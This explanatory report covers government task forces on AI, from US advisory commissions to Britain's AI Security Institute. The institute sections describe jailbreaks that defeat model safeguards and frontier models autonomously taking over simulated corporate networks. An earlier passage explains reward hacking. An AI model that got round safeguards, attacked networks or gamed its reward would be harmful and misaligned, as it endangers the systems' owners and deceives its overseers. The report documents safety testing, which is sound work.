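# Government Task Forces on AI Risk and the Case for Studying New Technologies Early

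## What is a government task force, and what can it do?

A government task force is a temporary body set up to study a question and advise the government on it. Governments also call such bodies commissions, panels, working groups or advisory committees, and use them for almost every subject. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) gives the US federal government's reported total for its 2023 budget year as 1,021 advisory committees of all kinds, including 264 in the health department and three in the housing department.

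Over the past decade, several governments have used bodies of this kind to study artificial intelligence (AI), particularly advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of a given time and the systems that experts expect to follow them. President Donald Trump announced one of the newest, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Most of these bodies started work before anyone could observe the technology's main effects. People disagree about whether such early work leads to better policy later, partly because they are vague about what a temporary advisory body can do.

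### Five kinds of body

You can learn more about a government body's powers from who created it and who sits on it than from its name.

In the narrow sense, a task force is part of the executive branch. A president, prime minister or minister creates it, gives it a job and can close it. The best-known AI example is Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023 and turned into a permanent institute later that year.

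A statutory commission has a firmer legal basis, because the legislature writes its task, its membership and usually its end date into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a survey by the US Congress's research staff, lists 174 that Congress created between 1989 and 2025. To be listed, a commission had to be temporary and either advisory or commemorative, members of Congress had to be involved in the appointments, and it had to report to Congress. One of the 174 is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), created in 2018.

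Legislators sometimes study an issue themselves. In February 2024, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and each appointed twelve members, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Such a group lacks a commission's independence from Congress, but its members can introduce their recommendations as bills, which outside commissioners cannot do.

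An interagency group brings together officials from several departments. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, and the Defense Department brought the National Security Agency. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. Members keep access to their own agencies' equipment and specialists, so the group can do technical work that a panel of eminent outsiders could only read about.

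A task force can also work out of public view if all its members are federal officials. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that is the basis for most US rules on advisory bodies, requires advisory committees to have a public charter, a fair balance of viewpoints and open meetings. But as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, the law covers a committee only if at least one member comes from outside the federal workforce.

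A standing institute is a permanent public body with its own staff and budget. It is not a task force, but a task force may turn into one or recommend one. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its American counterpart is the body that formed TRAINS. The Commerce Department renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and its name changed again in October 2026. Most standing institutes measure and advise, but the European Union's AI Office is a regulator, with authority from a statute that the EU had already passed. It can demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

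Police forces and prosecutors also use "task force" to mean a team that investigates crimes or brings lawsuits. Those teams enforce existing law, and the case for studying a technology early has little to do with them. A few task forces look like enforcers but are advisers. Advertising Law Updates' *NC and Utah AGs Launch AI Task Force* describes one that the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah formed with OpenAI, Microsoft and other AI developers. Attorneys general can sue companies, but they asked this group to identify emerging problems, draft basic safeguards for developers to follow and maintain a forum for coordinating responses.

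### From trigger to closure

Governments often create temporary bodies in response to a disaster, as with the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have mostly created AI bodies in anticipation of what the technology might do. Johnson's stated reason for the House task force was that AI could rapidly transform the economy and national security.

The body then receives a mandate, a written statement of what it must study, for whom and by when. Congress told NSCAI to "consider the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence, according to the law as quoted in NSCAI's short organisational summary, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Johnson and Jeffries asked their members how the United States could keep its lead in AI, while considering what guardrails might be appropriate.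 Neither mandate put the dangers of the technology first. A body with such a mandate can still examine risk, and both mandates covered national security, but a government that studies AI early is not necessarily studying AI risk early.

The rest of the life cycle is easiest to follow through a worked case. The Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2022) sets out the timetable that Congress gave the Veterans' Disability Benefits Commission in 2003:

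- Appoint the members within 60 days of the law's enactment.
- Hold the first meeting within 30 days of the appointment of a majority.
- Deliver the final report within 15 months of that meeting.
- Close down 60 days after the report.

If every step took the maximum time allowed, the report would arrive about 18 months after the law was enacted, and the commission would cease to exist about two months later. Other commissions have had anywhere from under six months to three years or longer to produce a final report, and deadlines for appointing members have ranged from 15 days to 18 months. Committees under the 1972 Act have a default limit of two years, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Brochure* from GSA, the agency that administers the Act. After that, a committee's charter lapses unless the government justifies a renewal or another law sets a different term.

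A task force spends much of its allotted time getting started. The Congressional Research Service warns that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices may take six months or more. A fixed calendar deadline makes this worse, because any delay at the start shortens the time left for the work. NSCAI had fixed deadlines, and its summary lists an interim report for May 2019 and a final report for October 2020. Congress passed the law in August 2018, so six months of setup would have left the commissioners about three months before their first report was due.

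Members of a task force gather evidence by holding hearings, inviting written submissions, requesting data from agencies and commissioning research. The members of the House AI task force met more than 100 experts. Their report ran to more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Claims Journal (2024), an insurance trade publication. How deeply a task force can investigate depends heavily on its staff. The September 11 commission employed 80 people full time, while some commissions have had few full-time staff or none.

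Once a task force has reported, others decide whether to act on its findings. In Britain, ministers customarily publish a response to an official inquiry. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress usually has no obligation to act on a commission's work or even reply to it. The task force then closes, unless the government extends it or transfers its staff and unfinished work to a successor.

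### Powers, and the usual limits

A task force's most dependable power is the power to convene. It can bring together company executives, academics and officials and keep them on one subject for months, which a busy legislature rarely manages. It can also draw attention to a question that would otherwise get little.

US statutes commonly entitle a commission to obtain the information it needs from federal agencies, but they seldom include any means of enforcement, so the commission may have no recourse if an agency stalls. Subpoena power, which lets a commission legally order people to hand over documents or testify, would solve this problem, but legislators are wary of giving it to unelected people. The Congressional Research Service found only 12 commissions since 1989 with subpoena power, and NSCAI is not among them. Congress sometimes limited the power even when it granted it. For example,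 the National Gambling Impact Study Commission could demand documents but could not compel witnesses to testify.

This is a serious gap for AI, since private companies hold most of the relevant facts. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date) know what they trained a model on, what it did in internal tests and what went wrong. An advisory body can ask them for this information, but they can usually decline.

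Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Testers might, for example, check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network without human help. This requires specialist staff, secure computers and access to the unreleased model, so a standing institute or an interagency group usually does it rather than a commission. In the United States, developers have given this access by agreement. NIST (2026), in a March briefing on its AI programmes, described memoranda of understanding with frontier labs that gave CAISI privileged access to models before and after deployment. The labs also waived their terms of service so that government testers could try to defeat a model's safeguards, and the two sides shared results confidentially. These terms are generous, but they last only as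 long as the companies are willing.

Finally, a task force can recommend actions, but it cannot normally make rules, and it has no money to spend on its proposals. A commission's own budget ranges from several hundred thousand dollars to a little over $10 million. In one well-known arrangement, Congress gave a commission's recommendations more force. Five times, it asked a commission to list military bases for closure and committed in advance to consider the list under fast-track procedures, which made it hard for individual members to keep a base in their own state or district open. No AI task force has a comparable arrangement. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), the announcement of the Super Intelligence Force did not specify what powers it would have.

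### Studying, preparing and regulating early

Here, "early" means before people can observe a technology's main effects. A government can be early even when the technology is already on sale, if the largest benefits and harms are still to come. It can also be late only a few years after an invention, if the effects came quickly.

Early action can mean study, preparation or regulation. For example, a government might be considering incident reporting, which is a duty or an agreement to tell the government when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. It *studies* the matter when it asks a commission what kinds of incident occur, who learns of them first and how aviation or medicine handles the same problem. It *prepares* when it trains staff to analyse reports, sets up a secure channel, agrees definitions with companies and keeps a draft bill ready. It *regulates* when it passes the bill,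 so that a company which hides an incident faces a penalty. Study costs a few salaries and binds nobody. Preparation costs more but doesn't change companies' legal duties. Regulation changes those duties, and reversing it takes another law.

Study, preparation and regulation overlap somewhat. A voluntary testing agreement counts as preparation, but it may delay a product or change its design much as a rule would. Still, much confusion comes from treating the three as the same thing. The fear that premature rules would lock a young industry into the wrong shape is not a reason to oppose a study. People who want binding rules, meanwhile, may suspect that a study is a way to avoid them. Critics of congressional commissions make this charge, saying that legislators get credit for addressing a controversy without having to take a position on it. Evidence about one kind of action is also not necessarily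 evidence about another. A badly timed regulation does not count against early study, and an excellent report does not prove that a rule based on it would have worked.

Timing is unusually difficult with AI because the technology changes faster than institutions do. Even the House task force, which was quick for such a body, took about ten months. In that time OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and three days after the task force delivered its report, the company announced o3, a much stronger successor. On the day of the report, co-chair Ted Lieu called it only a first step and said that, given the pace of change in software and hardware, "we don't know what we don't know".

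Passing a law takes even longer. Lead time is the time between starting work on a problem and having a rule or an institution in force. Even the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law about committee procedure, took nearly two years to pass after a House committee reported in December 1970 that the government should have a common policy on advisory bodies. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties taking effect later. Before it passed, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered.

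## What did government bodies say about advanced AI before 2023?

The European Commission left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal, an omission that was not unusual at the time. Few people who studied AI for a government before 2023 expected a single system to handle a wide range of intellectual work soon. Four early bodies left enough of a record to check: a White House subcommittee, NSCAI, an expert group in Brussels and a task force in Vermont. None of them focused mainly on highly capable AI.

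### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, chartered a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and from seven White House offices. The subcommittee was to coordinate federal work on AI, give technical and policy advice, and monitor the technology's progress. The White House co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 replies to a request for comments. The council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported the results that October and made 23 recommendations.

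The council used "general AI" to mean a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw a "broad chasm" between that and the narrow systems of the day, which each did one kind of job, such as recognising images. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called machines with broad human-level intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or before late 2036.

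The council concluded that long-term concerns about machines more intelligent than people "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities. The council expected work on existing problems to build the capacity to handle worse ones.

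The argument holds only if the two lists of policies are the same. They probably were for research money and technical hiring in 2016, but they differed for anything with a long lead time. A government that took general AI seriously as a possibility for the 2020s would have wanted legal power to get information from developers, and staff who could test their systems. The council instead recommended that industry keep the government updated voluntarily. The government did not require developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results until President Biden ordered it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

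The council also had reasons to doubt its own timeline. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who accepts those odds can call human-level AI "very unlikely" by 2036 only by placing nearly all of the probability between 2036 and 2040. The council reasonably described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, but Holdren and Smith then signed a confident 20-year forecast.

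Readers disagreed about how well the council had done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to a passage comparing the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons, and suspected that officials had chosen the milder one to avoid alarming the public.

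The 20-year forecast has ten years left, but its premise has already proved wrong. The council believed that expanding narrow systems had brought researchers little closer to general AI. Developers then trained language models on enormous amounts of text and found that one model could translate, write software and answer medical questions without separate training for each. By 2026 such models were proving new theorems.

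Other parts of the report have aged much better. The council warned that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and progress harder to monitor. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data, citing competition as one reason. The council also collected milestones that might show general AI was approaching. One was a robot that could clean a house as well as a person. Another was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could apply that knowledge to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. By the end of 2022, language models could do that sort of thing, though no robot was close to cleaning a house as well as a person. An official who reread the list that year would have had good reason to revise the timeline.

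On safety, the council reprinted five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. One of the problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its vision. Another is how to supervise work that is impractical to check often. Developers of frontier models still struggle with both. In the matching recommendation, the council asked AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of safety engineering, but it gave no federal agency a task.

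The officials behind the report had little time to follow it up, since Obama left office 100 days after it was published, but later administrations kept the companion research plan and updated it in 2019 and 2023. The idea of a group that tracks AI's progress came back in a December 2025 law. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, Congress told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings.

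### The National Security Commission

*Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that NSCAI's mandate to advance AI for national security also covered ethics and international law in military uses. General AI was within its scope because the 2018 law defined AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human".

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department chose one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, which included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The charter provided for a staff of 26 and about $5 million a year, according to Simonite's (2021) WIRED article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*. The 756-page final report came out in March 2021.

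*Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, listed five frontiers for the next decade of AI research: human-machine teamwork, new ways of learning, computing on small devices, better reasoning and, last, "more general" AI. The commissioners wrote that AI so far had "narrow and deep competencies", which differed fundamentally from human abilities. They were wary of prediction, pointing out that five years earlier few people would have foreseen programs whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. They cited the paper on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had described in 2020.

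The commissioners had noticed the most important technical development of their term. They took it as proof that AI is hard to forecast, which was true but gave Congress nothing to prepare for. The GPT-3 paper's main finding was that a much larger model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and the obvious next question was what an even larger model would do. The chapter then describes a future with real-time translation of obscure languages, simulations for disaster response, and drone footage combined with maps.

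Many of the same people soon took a different view. Four days after NSCAI closed in October 2021, Schmidt announced a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), led by NSCAI's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. In January 2025, less than four years after NSCAI had put general AI last on a list of research topics, SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) described an intense contest between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and predicted "the next level of AGI" that year.

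NSCAI had more success in getting its proposals into law. By its own count, the defence act that Congress passed in December 2020 included 19 of its recommendations, all made before its final report. The commission's staff had made adoption easy by writing draft legislation that members of Congress could copy. The next year's defence act required the Pentagon to report on the recommendations that concerned it and on the money spent pursuing them, according to AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*.

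This kind of count gives every provision the same weight. One of the 19 raised the standing of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center by having its director report to the deputy secretary of defence. The Pentagon merged the centre into a new office in 2022. Another provision directed the Pentagon to use an existing exchange programme to bring in AI specialists from technology companies.

Provisions like these led critics to question whose interests NSCAI served. Several commissioners came from companies competing for Pentagon contracts. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, told Simonite that it was an "extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Bajraktari replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry, and that legislators and agencies had appointed them. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center,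 a civil liberties group, supported some of the proposals, such as privacy assessments for AI systems that affect Americans, but thought that overall they heavily favoured deploying AI over constraining it. The mandate explains much of this emphasis, because Congress had asked the commission how to advance AI.

### Europe's red lines

The European Commission asked its High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines. The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and they worked on the text for nine months. The Commission released the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

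Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the members working on "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he recalled that the candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. The last of these is the closest the group came to a position on advanced AI. By his account, the group's chair asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry members then succeeded in getting "red lines" removed as well. The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. They treat general AI and superintelligence as speculative, long-term possibilities that many experts consider unrealistic, but recommend reassessing them regularly because the effects could be so large.

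Metzinger had lost an argument and was not a neutral witness, but his story is consistent over time. Three weeks before the guidelines were published, his slides for the European Parliament, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), described them as "strongly industry-dominated" and without non-negotiable red lines. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped him draft passages late in the process. The final text did not include them, according to Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger nonetheless told the research group AlgorithmWatch, in its *No red lines*, that the guidelines were the best document on the subject anywhere.

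He worried more that companies were using ethical debate to delay regulation, which he called "ethics washing" in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). For a while he seemed to be right. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI policy, and two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

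The EU did eventually regulate AI through the AI Act of 2024, whose preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and restates their seven requirements as non-binding principles. The Act's binding articles require human oversight, transparency and robustness for high-risk systems. Of Metzinger's three red lines, the Act bans only social scoring. It exempts military systems, including autonomous weapons, and does not prohibit AI that people cannot understand or control. It does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but that requirement owes little to the expert group because legislators added it late.

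### Vermont's task force

In 2018, Vermont's legislature set up the first AI task force in any US state. Its 14 members delivered a 35-page report in January 2020. Their main recommendation, according to Bonette in *Vermont Releases Report by Nation's First State-Led AI Taskforce*, was a permanent commission to support AI development and propose policies to keep it responsible, which suggests they thought one study would not be enough.

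The Vermont General Assembly took more than two years to respond. The governor approved *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence* in May 2022. The current text of the law, in the General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, provides for a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the state's technology agency and a 16-seat advisory council. Both deal only with AI that the state government develops, uses or buys. The council's *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2023) sets minimum standards for those systems.

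In January 2025, the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence asked in its *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025) to be renewed automatically every two years. It also asked for a wider role as a source of good practice for AI outside government, where it saw badly run private systems and criminal misuse already harming Vermonters. It noted that the Division had started with a single position and that going further would take money, staff and perhaps regulatory powers. The law as amended in 2026 abolishes the council on 30 June 2030, but the Division has no end date. This result is modest, but it exceeds that of New York City's task force on automated decisions. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update U.S. State and Local Government Task Forces Continue to Examine* (2020) reported that the task force's own co-chairs acknowledged criticism that their proposals did not go far enough.

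### Forecasts, people, definitions and institutions

| Body | What it foresaw | What it missed | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House subcommittee, 2016 | Secrecy at commercial labs; reward hacking; the need to track milestones | How soon language models would become general-purpose systems | A federal research plan, updated in 2019 and 2023 |
| NSCAI, 2018–2021 | Rivalry with China over AI; continued heavy investment | That general AI would soon be central to that rivalry | 19 recommendations in law by the end of 2020, by its own count; a private successor |
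| EU expert group, 2018–2020 | The need for human oversight; the danger of social scoring | The arrival of general-purpose models within a few years | Seven principles cited in the AI Act; a definition of AI |
| Vermont task force, 2018–2020 | That AI would need continuing attention | How long the state would take to act, and how narrowly | A state office; a council that lasts until 2030; a code of ethics |

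These bodies' forecasts were worst when they estimated how far away general AI was. They did better with conditional warnings, such as the council's point that competition could lead to secrecy. Officials can use such warnings to decide what to watch for, even if estimates of the date are wrong.

Governments reused definitions of AI more widely than forecasts, sometimes in unexpected places. The EU expert group described AI as systems that perceive their environment "through data acquisition", interpret the data and choose actions to reach a goal. The EU did not use that wording in the AI Act, whose definition follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Vermont's task force borrowed from the European group, and state law still defines AI as systems capable of "perceiving an environment through data acquisition". The definition is broad enough to cover modern language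 models, although its drafters did not expect them.

Some of the people involved also continued the work elsewhere. Terah Lyons, who helped run the 2016 subcommittee from the White House, became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, an organisation in which companies and non-profits discuss responsible practice. Schmidt and Bajraktari continued NSCAI's work at SCSP. It is hard to know how much credit the original bodies deserve, because Schmidt had money and access long before NSCAI existed and might have set up a similar group anyway.

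The clearest case that the four bodies had lasting value is institutional, but limited. Vermont has an office that probably would not exist without its task force, and the European group's principles gave legislators a starting point. But none of the four left behind a public team that could examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities, which several governments wanted by 2023.

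## How did Britain's task force become a permanent testing institute?

Britain was the first country to build such a team, although its ministers had originally wanted to develop the country's own AI capabilities and have the technology widely adopted. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also mentioned safety, but largely as a way to earn the public's trust.

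### From buying AI to testing it

The taskforce's emphasis soon shifted toward safety. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. Two months earlier he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, one of his main jobs would be safety research ahead of a global AI summit in Britain later that year. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement modelled on Britain's COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. He also agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

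On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks from the most advanced models. Hogarth wrote that without a neutral tester, AI companies might be "marking their own homework". The report left out the earlier plan to buy AI for public services.

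Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November at the Bletchley Park summit. The temporary task force had lasted a little over six months, about as long as some American commissions take to get started.

Hogarth had direct access to the Prime Minister, a summit with a fixed date, and funding that came before he had a detailed plan. He also needed no new law, because the taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and followed its ordinary rules on spending and appointments. But later prime ministers can rearrange a body created this way just as easily, since they don't need Parliament either.

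In February 2025, under Keir Starmer's Labour government, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which also houses a new AI Taskforce. The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. He was also director of the 2023 taskforce, and the new one is close to what Sunak first announced.

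The testing team has had four names and worked under three prime ministers, and it has outlasted the department that housed it.

### Staff, access and tools

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of such experience. By his count, the total rose from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. One veteran counts for as much as several newcomers on this measure, but the headcount grew as well. AISI's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) puts it at more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

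Civil service pay would not have attracted many of these people. The institute's job advertisements have offered up to £145,000 a year, about half of it a special allowance for technical talent on top of an ordinary government salary. Other specialists kept their old jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment. The taskforce also hired outside organisations, such as the security firm Trail of Bits, for work it could not yet do, and it had 11 partners by the time it became an institute.

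Getting access to models was harder than hiring staff. In June 2023 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI promised "early or priority access" for safety research, without saying how early or to what. At Bletchley Park, leading companies and 11 countries agreed to collaborate on safety tests. By the March 2024 Budget, the institute had tested one frontier model before its release, but Politico reported that April that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed such testing. Access improved in late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By February 2026 the institute had standing agreements with both companies.

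Researchers typically turn a question about harm into tasks they can score, then run the model through them many times. Often the developer supplies a version with its safeguards switched off, because the testers want to know what the model could do for someone who had got around the safeguards. Other researchers try to break the safeguards. The institute tells the developer what it found and publishes some of the results, sometimes only after the model is on sale.

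In May 2024 the institute also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use for free. Other governments, academics and companies can now run the same test in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. Inspect may matter more than any single finding about one model, because it can be used to test later models too.

### What the institute found

The institute's first published tests, run in April 2024 on models already available to the public, showed that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat the models' safeguards. By December 2025 the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to beat. For requests about biological weapons, its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one model and more than seven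 hours for another released six months later. The comparison covers only two models, but it shows that a developer who works at the problem can make an attack considerably harder.

The institute's most striking results come from testing models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated small and weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the later version also beat a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts,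 which no earlier model had done.

The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Earlier ranges had a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model began on a computer connected to the network, without a login for the company's systems. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department, which would give it control of that department's Windows machines. The testers gave it the goal and no further help.

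| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All three models came from OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent, which would still be bad for a defender, would have about a one in twenty chance of that result.

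The test conditions affect how worrying this result is. The developer's safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The testers had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The range had no cloud services or real users, which most organisations have. The designers had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but a mistake in setting up the router let them reach protected internal systems directly. Real networks contain plenty of mistakes like this, so it may not have made the test less realistic, but it certainly made it easier. The result is good evidence that these models can take over a well-defended network once they have a foothold, but weaker evidence that they could break in from outside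 and take over a network that people were actively defending.

The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and the Astra models beat it the first time the institute tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A test that every new model passes can no longer show which one is more dangerous, so even a well-staffed testing body can run out of useful tests before it has built new ones.

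The institute also compared the hacking abilities of closed models, which developers run on their own computers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The gap between them gives an idea of how long others have to prepare. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays where it is, people will be able to download something as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so from then on it will be little reassurance that the institute tested with safeguards off.

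### What companies and ministers did with the results

Companies have fixed specific weaknesses that government testers found. In September 2025 Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, one technique that works across many kinds of forbidden request, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, some of which led to engineering fixes. Both companies gain from looking cooperative, but they described particular flaws and repairs, and outsiders could not have found some of those flaws without unusual access.

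It is harder to find a release that a company cancelled or postponed because of the institute, and the Zero Energy result shows why its influence is difficult to trace. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. But OpenAI had already said, after its own preliminary tests, that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch, before the institute published anything. The institute may have influenced the decision in private, since it had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. Its published results at least give the public a second opinion from an organisation that isn't selling the model.

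The institute has had direct access to the Prime Minister. Until September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then stepped back from both jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office published a letter to him from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The same day he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and called for a deal among the G20 countries in 2027. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems,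 according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

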